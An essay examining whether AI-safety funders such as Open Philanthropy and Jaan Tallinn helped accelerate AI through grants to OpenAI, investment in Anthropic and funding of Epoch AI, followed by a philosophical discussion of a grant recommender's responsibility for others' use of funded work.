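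That zero is easy to accept, because OpenAI had already started. The harder question is whether the money helped it grow. Another commenter compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model. If OpenAI could already afford n draws, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of at least one success by

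0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

That is 26 percentage points with no other money, about 9.5 points with $100 million of other money, and about a thousandth of a point with $1 billion. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that its donors had given roughly $135 million. If so, the grant supplied more than a fifth of the donations, and the 9.5-point estimate is the closest.

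The commenter made up the cost and the 1% for illustration, so the 9.5 points are not an estimate of the grant's effect. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, also thought the comparison was poor. In that person's experience, investors in a pure research company responded to a good story and modest progress, so OpenAI could have raised more money without a spectacular result. Nobody can test whether that was true in 2017. By the commenter's own account, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's turn to commerce.

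The foundation could still have foreseen a good deal. It knew that OpenAI was trying to advance AI and that general support would pay for that. Its main argument for the grant was that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, and an organisation with that much influence can do harm as well as good. Hoffman had seen within weeks that the grant would lend OpenAI credibility. No careful evaluator could have predicted ChatGPT, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design it runs on, until three months after the grant. But given what the foundation knew, leaving acceleration out of the published case was a mistake by the standards of 2017, even if the grant turned out to do no harm.

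### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

The researchers who left OpenAI in December 2020 had disagreed with its leadership over how to build AI, and they launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard the news, and in 2021 led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million and included Dustin Moskovitz. Unlike Open Philanthropy's grant, Tallinn's investment gave him a share of the company, so he would profit if it did well.

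Anthropic was open about its plans to work on capabilities. When it announced the round, it promised research on making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, but it also spoke of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

Tallinn's reasons are harder to check than Open Philanthropy's, because they come mostly from what he said afterwards. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, an interview from April 2023, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that an investor who worried about AI could take the place of one who did not, and perhaps steer the company. He welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. Investing would also signal approval, which he discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who had first persuaded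 him that AI was dangerous.

He turned down a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy instead, whom he trusted to represent his worries. In a podcast recorded in April 2026, he later told the physicist Steve Hsu that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. The institute had organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic did not sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still called Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude, which it could have released much earlier. But he was no longer sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems.

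Tallinn's influence shrank further as the company grew. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, then its most capable model. Tallinn told Hsu that this was the first serious example of an AI company restraining itself, but that he had played no direct part in it. Anthropic's board had expanded, individual investors had less say, and events moved too fast for someone who lived elsewhere. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had both looked for an organisation that would become important and hoped to guide it from the inside. A funder who picks well should expect to lose influence, because a company that succeeds on that scale acquires other investors and no longer needs the early ones.

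Anthropic has become important. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 650 times the size of the round that Tallinn led. Reports of its total value differ. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives more than $2 trillion at the opening price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the close. The share price fell from $111.50 to about $97 that day, which explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from different ways of counting the shares.

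Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire, though Semafor had already called him one in 2023. He has become more pessimistic about AI. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he told the BBC in December that AI training must stop, and that he expects human extinction within a few years if people do not keep AI under control. He said it was encouraging that the American government had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

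Critics ask why Tallinn invests in AI at all, given his views. Some think people worried about AI should have agreed not to help another AI company get started. Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a higher price. He thinks the founders chose investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. He also gives away more when he is richer, and his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly. It is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

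Most of this defence depends on the claim that other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway. That is plausible, given how easily other researchers who left OpenAI have raised money. But, as with RLHF, it also weakens the case that the investment did good. If outside investors would have produced much the same Anthropic, then taking their place mainly changed who owned the shares. The benefit would then be the donations that Tallinn's profits make possible, but he has admitted that the money might have arrived too late to help, because for years he could not easily sell shares in a private company.

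Tallinn also accepts that the criticism is fair when applied to a policy for everyone in his position rather than to one investor. If ten careful investors each reason that the money will come from somewhere anyway, together they may supply much of it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in work that he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. He does not regret the profit he gave up, partly because he finds it hard to identify anything to fund that he is confident would not do more harm than good. Tallinn has said that the same uncertainty comes up repeatedly in SFF's debates.

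The hardest part of the counterfactual is whether Anthropic made the race worse. Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to work on safety. That became impossible once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others, because a company that slowed down would drop out of the race. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board, so by his own account one company he funded helped spoil the plan of another. But OpenAI had ended DeepMind's lead before Anthropic existed. And if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or only made it faster.

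Tallinn foresaw the main danger, proliferation, and went ahead because he judged the alternative no better. The investment was a calculated risk, and people can criticise it without accusing him of overlooking anything. In 2021 he could not have known how large Anthropic would become, or that ChatGPT would set off a boom the following year. But he did have some warning about influence, because he had backed DeepMind and seen Google buy it in 2014.

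### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI collects data on the computing power and money that go into leading AI systems, and publishes forecasts of where the trends lead. This work looks much safer than building AI models and, like the agent test, is meant to give governments warning. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main early funder, described its grants in a few lines about forecasting and did not discuss possible harm.

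In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new and very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that developers could not train on them. The following month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work.

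Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder over this. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some of them from OpenAI.

No one has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the problems. But a company can also use such problems to choose between versions of its model. The secrecy also did harm by denying the mathematicians a choice. Some might have refused to help OpenAI, or at least asked for different terms.

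In April 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director and had spoken for it in the FrontierMath dispute. Mechanize builds simulated work tasks on which AI companies can train and test their models, and its founders want AI eventually to do all the work in the economy. In an advertisement in the notes to the Tallinn episode of Hsu's podcast, Mechanize describes the leading AI companies as its customers and claims that it contributed to a breakthrough in their models' coding ability. It offers salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for technical jobs, including one building tests for misaligned behaviour. The advertisement is poor evidence of what Mechanize has achieved, but it shows clearly what the company sells. Its products are much like the agent test, except that AI developers buy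 them.

Critics see this as charitable money paying for skills and reputations that the founders then used to speed up what the donors feared. The founders disagree with the donors about the facts. They had argued publicly that automation would bring enormous benefits and that fears of an AI takeover were exaggerated, so they did not betray their stated beliefs. Epoch's defenders can also point out that three departures do not make its data less useful to people who want to prepare for advanced AI.

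Here too, it is uncertain what would have happened without the funding. Other companies also sell training tasks to AI developers, so the developers would probably have bought similar tasks without Mechanize. The founders could have started such a company from a university or an industry job. But their years at Epoch studying what drives AI progress and getting to know people in the field probably helped them raise money and find customers. A donor's share of the responsibility depends on how much its funding helped, and there is no good way to measure that.

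When Epoch began in 2022, an evaluator could have predicted that some of its staff would leave for industry, as graduates of safety fellowships sometimes do, though nobody could have predicted Mechanize itself. The FrontierMath dispute was easier to foresee. Hard tests are expensive and AI companies want them, so an evaluator could have asked whether Epoch would accept a developer's money and whether it would disclose it.

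Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) knew all this when they considered Epoch in 2026. SFF lists $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz for Epoch, about 1% of the round, and gives the purpose as "General support". The entry gives no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators discussed FrontierMath and Mechanize or decided that neither mattered any longer. The recommendation is fairly easy to defend, because the people who founded Mechanize no longer work at Epoch and cutting its funding would mostly hurt those who stayed. But if Epoch signed a second secret contract with an AI company, the evaluators could not call it unforeseeable.

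### Hindsight and selection

These examples show that a funder worried about AI can end up helping a company that builds it, or training people who later build it. They are very weak evidence of how often this happens, because critics had already singled them out. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* counts more than 570 grants in its AI programme. Hardly anyone outside the field could name more than a few of them, and the OpenAI grant would probably be the first.

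Studying only notorious grants can make serious harm look much more common than it is. People have little reason to write about a grant that pays for a useful dataset or a competent researcher and hurts nobody. In a made-up example, 20 of 570 grants did serious harm, and half of those became notorious, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. Someone who studied only the 15 or so notorious grants would conclude that roughly two thirds of all grants do serious harm, when the true share is under 4%.

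Real harm can also go unnoticed. If a published idea helped many developers a little, or a fellowship led a talented engineer to a job in capabilities, nobody might ever connect the result with the grant. Successes are hard to see too, because a disaster that a grant prevented never happens. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the risks these donors worry about may only become apparent in the future, so donors get little feedback on whether their strategies work. Someone who believes that AI will soon cause a catastrophe will judge the OpenAI grant far more harshly than someone who expects AI to go well, even if they agree about everything that has happened so far.

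The three examples are not independent either. OpenAI was involved in all of them. The researchers who connected OpenAI with Open Philanthropy in 2017 included a future founder of Anthropic. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic and later gave money to Epoch through SFF. If this small group shared a blind spot, it could have affected all three decisions, and a funder outside the group might have a very different record.

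Hindsight is easier to guard against when a funder has published its reasons. Because Open Philanthropy did so in 2017, anyone can see that it overlooked acceleration and was right about how important OpenAI might become. Tallinn's doubts about Anthropic are known mainly from interviews he gave after the boom had begun, when hindsight could have affected how he remembered them. It would be fairer to have new evaluators judge old applications without knowing what happened next. That might work for an obscure research grant, but it would be hard to find a qualified evaluator who didn't already know what happened to OpenAI.

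## Is a recommender responsible for what others do with the money?

In each of these disputes, critics objected to something done by people other than the funder. OpenAI's researchers built its models, Anthropic's founders chose to compete with OpenAI, and three former employees of Epoch started Mechanize. A grant-recommendation body is one step further removed because it does not supply the money, so it might reasonably ask whether it bears any responsibility for such actions.

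The fourth policy depends on the principle that a recommending body is responsible for the foreseeable consequences of its recommendations, including those that come about through other people's choices. The main argument for this principle is consistency. The agent test makes people safer only if officials read the scores and act on them, and those officials, like the AI companies, have no connection with the grant. A body that counts the benefit of the officials' decisions needs a reason to leave out the harm from the companies' decisions. It could offer four: the companies chose freely, nobody at the body intended the harm, someone else would have funded the test anyway, and the body only gave advice.

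*What to Expect from SFC*, an update by SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced in 2026, deals partly with how the company relates to risk and autonomy. In *Grant Funding Award*, its template letter for grants to companies, SFC tells the recipient that neither SFC nor Tallinn accepts responsibility for anything the recipient does or fails to do. The recipient must also protect them both against any claims that arise from the recipient's business. Clauses like these are ordinary, and they settle who pays if somebody sues, but not what the evaluators should have thought about beforehand. In the same letter SFC restricts the money to an agreed purpose and thanks the company for its "positive contributions to the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity".

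### Blame and prediction

Being responsible for a harm can mean deserving blame for it, or having a reason to consider it before acting. An engineer who designs a mountain road knows that some drivers will drink, speed and go over the edge. Nobody blames her for what drunk drivers do, but she still has a good reason to put up a barrier, even though a crash would be the driver's own fault. People can also deserve blame when no harm occurs. An evaluator who recommends a friend's project without reading the application deserves some blame even if the project turns out well.

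How much a recommender is to blame for a harm depends on what she knew, how much care she took and what pressure she was under. Her reason to consider the harm when deciding depends instead on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether her decision affects it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that people use the idea of a cause to predict what will happen under certain conditions, to explain what has already happened, and to decide how much of the result to attribute to a particular person. Courts mostly explain and attribute, but an evaluator assessing an application needs to predict, because nothing has happened yet. Several defences that a body might offer come from the courtroom, and they work much better there than in assessing applications.

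The law also makes people responsible for harms they did not cause, if they bear the risk. An employer has to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, and an insurer pays for fires it did not start. A grant-recommendation body could voluntarily take on such a risk by promising to follow up on its grants and help repair any damage, even if no one could show that it was at fault. SFF is far from doing this, since it generally does not track its grantees.

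### Others chose freely

An AI company that trains its agents on the published tasks does so freely and knowingly. We usually attribute the results of a free and informed choice to whoever made it. So if the training helps bring about dangerous AI, the company is responsible, not the people who paid for the tasks.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken and starts a fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire, he has burned down the forest, but if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down. *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, an Oxford Royale guide for students, gives their condition as a later act that is "free, voluntary and informed". Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*,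 or new intervening act, and say it breaks the chain of causation.

The metaphor is a little misleading, because the forest would not have burned without the cigarette. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, legal causation can limit a defendant's liability even after he is proved to be a cause in this sense. The court judges whether to hold him responsible for the result, often considering common sense and policy.

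Courts have to limit how far along a chain of consequences they hold someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result commits a murder, and the law cannot hold the doctor responsible for the victim's death. But the doctor could not have foreseen the murder, whereas an evaluator can easily foresee that AI companies will try to raise their scores.

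A person who makes harm possible can be responsible for it even when someone else freely and deliberately causes it. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief came in and stole some jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he had a duty to secure the house, and locking the door was meant to prevent theft. A grant-recommendation body has taken on a job for the funder, although it has made no similar undertaking to the public. The funder relies on the evaluators to notice what a careful person would notice, including the most obvious way the companies measured by a test could use it.

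The agent test also differs from the forest fire in that it may involve no wrongdoer. The stranger with the petrol is clearly doing wrong, but a company that trains its agents on public tasks is doing something legal and ordinary, perhaps only to keep up with its rivals. Dozens of companies could together bring dangerous AI closer without any of them behaving badly by the usual standards. The danger would be just as great, and the body could not blame anyone else for it.

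The companies probably deserve most of any blame for the training. But an evaluator who counted the harm as zero for that reason would be making a mistake, like an engineer who left out a crash barrier because drunk drivers are to blame for their own crashes.

### We did not intend it

An evaluator who recommends the agent test wants a warning, and regards the AI companies' training as an unwelcome side effect. Her intention can matter a great deal under the *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb the civilians to break the enemy's will, even if the same number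 die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes four conditions that Joseph Mangan set out in 1949. In simpler words, they are:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The person has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

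Publishing research tasks is harmless in itself, and an honest evaluator does not want AI companies to train on them. Whether this harmful training is a means of warning officials depends on how the non-profit expects to get their attention. If officials will read the scores because they trust the non-profit, the warning does not depend on the training. But if the non-profit hopes that companies will compete publicly for the top score, so that newspapers cover the test and officials learn of it, the warning depends on the race, and the non-profit can no longer call the race a side effect.

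The rule against using harm as a means also counts against withholding safety funding in the hope that an accident will prove useful, because the accident is then the means. A funder who pays for a risky but valuable project does not rely on an accident and would be glad if none happened. Someone might defend withholding the money on the grounds that it only allows an accident and does not cause one, but the distinction between causing and allowing harm is separate from the rule about means and needs its own defence.

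The requirement of a proportionate reason causes most of the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo finds five considerations in the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. If funding the agent test brought dangerous AI forward, the effect could be extremely bad. But it would depend only weakly on the grant, since companies can write their own tasks, and it would not be close to the grant, since several other people's decisions lie in between. Some companies will almost certainly train on the test's tasks, but it is much less certain that this would bring powerful AI forward noticeably. The obligation to prevent the harm is probably stronger for a body whose purpose is to protect humanity's future than for a general science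 foundation.

Good intentions alone justify very little. A doctor could not defend treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying she only meant to relieve the pain. She has to compare the harm with the benefit and look for a safer treatment. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee causing harm must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. For the agent test, this might mean keeping half the tasks secret. The test would then be less convincing as a warning, because outsiders could not check the hidden half. SFF would also have to relax its default that grantees publish their results openly.

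People also disagree about which harms are intended, and their disapproval affects their answers. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit, knowing it will affect the environment and not caring. When the plan would harm the environment, 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally, but when the plan would help, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Someone who already dislikes the agent test may therefore be more likely to believe its backers accepted the harm on purpose, while the evaluators who approved it will be more likely to call the harm a side effect.

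The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that suits grant-making better because it contains no absolute prohibitions. He thought a harm needs more benefit to justify it if someone deliberately involves the victims to further her own purpose. The agent test involves nobody in this way, so by Quinn's standard a smaller benefit would justify it. But the evaluator still has to compare the benefit with the harm, which she cannot do if she has left the harm out.

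### Someone else would have paid

Christiano and Tallinn used replaceability to argue about facts, such as who else would have developed RLHF or invested in Anthropic. It can also support a moral argument. Suppose another funder will pay for the agent test if SFF turns it down. The same tasks will appear and the same companies will train on them. Refusing would change nothing, so what the companies do cannot make SFF's recommendation wrong.

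Bernard Williams examined this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored an important fact, that each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. He considered it unreasonable to expect George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that the efficient choice.

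Tallinn invested in Anthropic because his money would replace money from people who did not care, which is close to the colleague's argument. Wei Dai, who declined to invest, reacted more like George. But Williams's objection has less force for an evaluator. She advises on someone else's money for the sake of people she will never meet, and avoiding personal involvement in harm would be a poor reason to leave them worse off. If a careful funder would make the non-profit run the agent test more safely than a careless one, she should want the careful one to pay.

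Replaceability is a weak defence against blame, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill a man at the same moment. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet each is clearly responsible. Hart and Honoré, and later the legal scholar Richard Wright, therefore preferred to ask whether an act was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS, as Wright shortened it), rather than whether the harm would have happened without it. One huntsman's shot, together with the victim's position and the other circumstances, was enough to kill the man, and without that shot the rest of that set would not have been enough. The shot is therefore a cause, and so is the other huntsman's by the same reasoning.

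The funder who paid for the agent test helped to bring it about, even if a second funder was ready to pay. If one person gives a man a lethal dose of slow poison and another fatally wounds him before it takes effect, the person who wounded him caused the death. Like the poison, the second funder's money would have had the same result but never took effect.

Whether another funder would step in matters much more before the evaluators decide than after. If another funder would pay for an identical test six months later, the grant only brings the warning and the harm forward by six months. This replaceability gives the evaluators a real reason to count less of both the harm and the benefit, but it does little to excuse them afterwards. Most of the other defences, by contrast, do more to protect a body from blame than to justify ignoring the harm.

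People sometimes say that they make no difference when they really make a very small one. Jonathan Glover attacked this mistake in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. They then begin to have doubts about the morality of this, so on the next raid they change their method. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody. But each has taken

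100 bowls × 1/100 of a lunch = 1 lunch

and the villagers are as hungry as before.

A free public test can spread its effects just as thinly. Suppose it saves 200 teams at AI companies half a day each, because they do not have to write certain tasks themselves. No team would care much about half a day, but together they gain 100 working days. That may still be trivial for such a large industry, but an evaluator can know this only by adding up the small effects. If she habitually rounds each one down to zero, she will miss larger totals in other cases.

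Glover's arithmetic does not help if one funder's decision really makes no difference. If two foundations would each pay for the agent test should the other refuse, neither can stop it alone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Tallinn has accepted a criticism of this kind. Foundations can talk to each other, so an evaluator who relies on the claim that another foundation will pay should at least have asked it.

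### We only gave advice

A body like SFF can also say that it only advises and that the funder is free to ignore it. Someone who acts on advice has made their own decision, so the responsibility is theirs.

In law, a person who advises or helps someone can be responsible for the harm that follows, even if nobody can show that the advice changed the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people usually have many reasons for what they decide, and it may be impossible to know whether they would have decided differently without one of them.

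An Alabama court went further in *State v. Tally* (1894). Some brothers were pursuing a man named Ross to kill him, and one of Ross's relatives sent a telegram to warn him. A judge named Tally telegraphed the operator and asked him not to deliver the warning, and the brothers killed Ross. The court treated Tally as an accomplice because his help had made the killing easier, and it did not require proof that the warning would have saved Ross. Unlike Tally, who wanted to help the killers, no evaluator of the agent test wants to help reckless developers, so the case is little guide to how much blame she would deserve. But it does show that a person can contribute to a harm that might have happened without her.

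SFF's advice is also closer to a decision than the word "advice" suggests. A Speculator can commit Tallinn's money without consulting him about the grant, and in the main round Tallinn specifies how far to defer to each evaluator. The more a funder defers to recommenders, the less they can disclaim responsibility on the grounds that he was free to refuse.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), asks how one person can be accountable for something that many people did together. The Allied raids on Dresden in 1945 involved so many aircraft that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Kutz argues that each airman is accountable for the destruction because he intentionally took part in a joint undertaking. Producing the agent test is also a joint undertaking, shared by the evaluators, the funder and the non-profit. If faulty scoring code misled officials, the evaluators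 would share the blame on Kutz's account, because the test was partly their project. They have no joint undertaking with the AI companies, so his account gives much less reason to blame them for the companies' training.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a broader view in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, if she contributed to the wrong and knew or should have known that she was doing so. Her complicity is worse if the wrong is grave, if her contribution was important, and if she made it freely and with full knowledge. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid agencies fed people who might otherwise have died, but men who had organised the killing controlled the camps and used the aid to keep their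 power. Some agencies left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin think an aid worker could be complicit and still be right to stay, if she did enough good.

By these standards, the evaluators would be only slightly complicit in what developers did with the agent test. They would know about it in advance, but they would not share the developers' aims, and the developers could manage without the test. Evaluators who recommended money for a company like Mechanize would be much more complicit, because its business is selling training tasks to AI developers.

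Complicity also requires someone else to do wrong, and people disagree about whether the AI companies do. Someone who shares Bengio's view of the companies may think it wrong to train on the tasks, while someone who shares Carlsmith's view of Anthropic may not. Both could agree that the test would save developers a week and leave the world a week less to prepare. The evaluators should take that lost week into account whether or not the companies are doing wrong.

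Advisers can pass on much of the responsibility if they tell the funder what they have noticed. Under Hart and Honoré's condition, another person's choice relieves earlier actors of responsibility only if it is informed. If the evaluators write that AI companies will probably train on the tasks, and Tallinn pays anyway, he has made a decision about that risk. If they noticed the risk but left it out, he has not made that decision, and they cannot excuse themselves by saying he was free to refuse.

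### Whether to divide the responsibility

Suppose that one evaluator, the funder and the non-profit could each have stopped the agent test. Parfit gives a good reason not to assign each of them a third of the responsibility for any harm when making a decision. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If you count only your share of the lives saved, you will go to the platform, because a quarter of a hundred is 25, which is more than ten. But then only the miners survive, whereas all 110 people would survive if you went elsewhere.

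Thinking in shares can also lead people to approve harmful grants. In a made-up example, the agent test produces a warning worth 40 and does 100 in harm, so it leaves the world worse off by 60. The evaluator, the funder and the non-profit each count the warning in full, because they all want it, but only a third of the harm, because they split responsibility three ways. Each compares 40 with about 33 and supports the test. Dividing both numbers by three would avoid the mistake, but it is simpler to divide neither. Each should compare what will happen with the test and without it.

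Blaming the funder for a harm does not reduce the blame that the evaluator deserves. In most legal contexts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is one of the causes of a harm can be responsible for all of it. A court may still have to divide the damages so that the victim does not collect them twice. The funder and the evaluator may deserve different amounts of blame. An evaluator who missed the danger because SFF told her she could skim is less at fault than one who saw it and kept quiet, and SFF would be at fault for the skimming.

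The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) involves many people in each recommendation. It describes its approach as hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for a few large successes, and tells applicants that it delegates to the Recommenders' judgment. Twelve Recommenders advised Tallinn in 2025, and SFF withheld the names of three at their request, so outsiders cannot ask those three for their reasons. The funder relies on the evaluators, the evaluators rely partly on what the applicant has written, and the payer checks the paperwork. Each of them could honestly believe that asking what AI companies would do with the agent test was someone else's job.

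The body is in the best position to prevent this, because it writes the application form, helps choose the evaluators and decides how closely they must read. It could make one evaluator responsible for asking who else would use a project's results. That evaluator would also need to learn what happened after earlier grants. Otherwise, AI companies could train on a project's tasks for a year and the next panel might renew the grant without knowing.

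## Could a funder escape the problem by staying out or by ignoring indirect effects?

Predicting what other people will do with a grant is slow work, and evaluators will often get it wrong. A body could avoid the task by recommending no AI projects, or by judging each project only on what the grantee will do. There is a serious argument from moral philosophy for each policy.

### The case for staying out

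The best argument for staying out relies on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In an example that Philippa Foot published in 1984, you are driving to a beach to rescue five people from the rising tide. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow, and someone on it cannot get out of your way. Most people think you must not run that person over, even though the five will drown if you stop. The *doctrine of doing and allowing* offers an explanation: the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm.

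Much of ordinary morality depends on the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if the difference did not matter, nobody could object to bombing innocent civilians when this reduced the total number of deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry over our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

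If the body recommends the agent test and AI companies use the tasks to build dangerous agents sooner, the body has helped to cause a harm. If it turns the test down and officials miss the danger, it has only failed to prevent a harm that other people were causing anyway. The people who would bear the risk of the test also haven't agreed to it. So the body should refuse when in doubt, and it will nearly always be in doubt about AI.

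This argument needs a second principle, because the agent would do good as well as harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, take this point from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A driver who ran over the walker would also be actively saving five people. To explain why she must stop, we have to add that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for doing them an equal amount of good. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the *harm-benefit asymmetry*.

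An evaluator could apply it by giving extra weight to any harm she helps to cause. Suppose she expects the agent test to do 30 units of good through its warning and 20 units of harm through the companies' training. With equal weights, the test has a net benefit of 10 units. If she counts the harm double, the result is 30 − 40 = −10, and she rejects the test. The extra weight makes her more cautious but does not keep her out of AI. She would still recommend a better test that did 50 units of good for the same harm, and she would hardly hesitate to support a way of verifying an AI treaty, which companies could not use to improve their models.

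### The paralysis argument

Even a modest asymmetry causes trouble once people consider all the indirect effects of what they do. MacAskill and Mogensen argue from roughly these premises:

1. Almost anything you do will indirectly cause many harms and prevent many others, in ways you cannot foresee.
2. You have no more reason to expect the harms if you act than if you do nothing.
3. Harm that you do counts for more than harm that you allow, and for more than an equal benefit that you provide.
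4. A benefit that you provide does not count for more than one that you allow to happen.
5. The unforeseeable effects of an act are much larger than the foreseeable ones.

The usual asymmetries seem to imply that you should do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting still at home. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and that anyone who accepts the asymmetries has to explain how to avoid it.

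Even a trip to the supermarket could have effects this large. Your car delays other drivers by a second or two, and some of them will conceive a child later that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and her descendants do then results partly from your trip. MacAskill and Mogensen report that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that three in every thousand accidents involve a death. By those figures, about one motorist in a hundred has a fatal accident. Once your trip has changed a few hundred births, it has probably led to several deaths. It has probably prevented about as many, because the people who would otherwise have been born would have had accidents too.

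If harm counts for more than benefit, the lives saved do not make up for the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine enchanted dice that will either kill or save someone, with roughly equal chances, and a one-dollar prize for rolling them. Most people who accept the harm-benefit asymmetry would not roll the dice.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the lives you save by acting do not also get extra weight. They use a different example, in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. Obviously you should let the five be saved, so saving people yourself is not specially important. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, identify this claim as the answer to the natural objection that unforeseen benefits are just as likely as unforeseen harms.

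The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that n people will die and n will be saved whether you act or sit still, though not the same people. If harm that you do counts k times as much as a benefit, the unforeseeable effects of acting come to

n − kn = −(k − 1)n

If you sit still, you only allow the deaths, so the total is n − n = 0. With k = 2 and n = 1,000, going out for milk counts as the loss of 1,000 lives, which outweighs the benefit of anything you could buy.

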